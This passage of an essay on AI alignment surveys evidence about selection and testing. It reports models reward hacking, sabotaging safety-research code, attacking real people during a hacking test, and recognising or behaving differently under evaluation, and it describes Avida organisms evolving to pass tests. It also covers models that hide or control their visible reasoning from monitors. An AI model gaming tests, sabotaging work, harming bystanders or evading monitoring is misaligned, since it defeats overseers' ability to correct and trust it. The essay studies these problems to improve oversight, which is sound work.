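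Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, objects to using evolution as a guide here. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he points out that evolution selects genes, which set up a brain's learning rules and its sources of pleasure and pain, and that the brain then learns from its own experience. Evolution therefore didn't train modern people in one environment and then release them into another. A person who grows up today is a new training run on new data, so comparing that person's behaviour with an early human's means comparing two separately trained systems. Pope thinks gradient descent, which adjusts the weights that directly produce a network's behaviour, is much closer to what happens within one person's lifetime.

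Pope's objection is a good one against treating the human case as a forecast for language models, but it matters less for some other ways of making machines. Turing's plan to select child machines and then educate them has the same two stages as human evolution, as does any search that scores learning rules by the systems they produce. The argument of Hubinger and colleagues also doesn't depend on the comparison with evolution. The CoinRun network went to the wrong place even though it had no second stage of learning after its training. Pope's objection leaves open how often such failures happen and whether developers can prevent them.

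Some evidence from 2025 supports both sides. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating worked. As it learned to cheat, it also began to behave badly in unrelated situations. When asked to work on the code of a safety research project, it sabotaged the work 12 per cent of the time, although the fitness function had not rewarded sabotage. When the researchers added a line to the training instructions saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent, but the model still cheated almost every time. The two models therefore had nearly the same scores and cheated about as often, but had learned quite different things, as Hubinger and colleagues would expect. The researchers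 could also influence what the model learned by adding a single sentence, which evolution could not do.

A more recent case is harder to reconcile with the optimistic view. In July 2026, during one of UK AISI's hacking tests, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated too. It often attacked even when, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results, though Mythos 5 was the clearest case. Whatever its training had selected for, it produced a model that could recognise the harm to real people and still attack, so the failure wasn't simply a lack of information.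 That doesn't establish a hidden long-term objective like the one in the deceptive case, and a strong habit of finishing tasks might be enough to explain the behaviour.

### Tests that a machine can recognise

The deceptive case requires a machine that can tell when people are testing it, but much simpler systems have evolved something similar without any understanding. Charles Ofria, one of the developers of Avida, wanted to study digital organisms whose rate of copying stayed constant. His system measured each new mutant in a separate test environment and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. This worked for a while, and then copying rates began to rise. Lehman and colleagues explain that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. They therefore passed the test and copied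 quickly everywhere else.

Ofria then made the test use the same random mix of inputs that the organisms normally received. The organisms evolved to perform only some of the time the tasks that sped up their copying. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent while the organisms lived, and removing any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

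Researchers call a language model's ability to recognise that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. If the model had passed 1,000 such tests without a failure, the usual upper limit on its failure rate would be 0.3 per cent. Excluding the 96 per cent in which it considered that it might be being tested would leave 40 tests and raise the limit to about 7 per cent. Even that limit assumes that the 40 are typical of ordinary use, which they probably aren't.

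Discounting all those cases may be too strict, because a model can suspect a test and still behave as it would have done anyway. Anthropic tried to measure how often awareness of a test shaped a model's choices, using tools that read the model's internal activity and a second model to judge whether awareness had affected a particular choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026), who writes on the forum LessWrong, reports that it had in 43 per cent of the audit records for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how the choices changed. The test results look better than the model's ordinary behaviour would if it mostly became more careful, but might look worse if it mostly took the situation less seriously, so the percentage alone can't be used to correct the score.

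Mythos 5 made the opposite mistake when it treated real people as part of a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions that the situation may be simulated. Good behaviour is much weaker evidence when the model recognises the test, because a deceptive model would behave as well as a safe one.

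Testers could once hope to spot the problem by reading what a model wrote while it worked. UK AISI finds that this is becoming less reliable, because models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are getting better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these findings, that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Like Ofria, they consider it essential to monitor a system in use as well as test it beforehand.

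Outside testers have usually had less information than the developers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside testers can't learn enough by examining only the final version of a model shortly before its release. A dangerous model might already have done harm inside the company, and the risk also depends on the company's own monitoring. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, wants outside testers to have the same access as employees. They could then see how a model behaved throughout its development, including in situations nobody had designed as a test.

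Evaluators with more access would still have to decide what to measure. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but she says it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them. This is the selection problem on a much larger scale. If developers keep adjusting a model until its alignment scores are good, those scores are no longer an independent test.

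Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown is "very unlikely" in the company's models. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately designed training to go wrong, an examination of the models' own training, and an alignment assessment of the models themselves. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support a stronger conclusion, but only to the extent that they wouldn't all fail for the same reason. Evaluation awareness could be such a reason, because it might have distorted both the new assessment and the record of earlier models. The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

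Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one.
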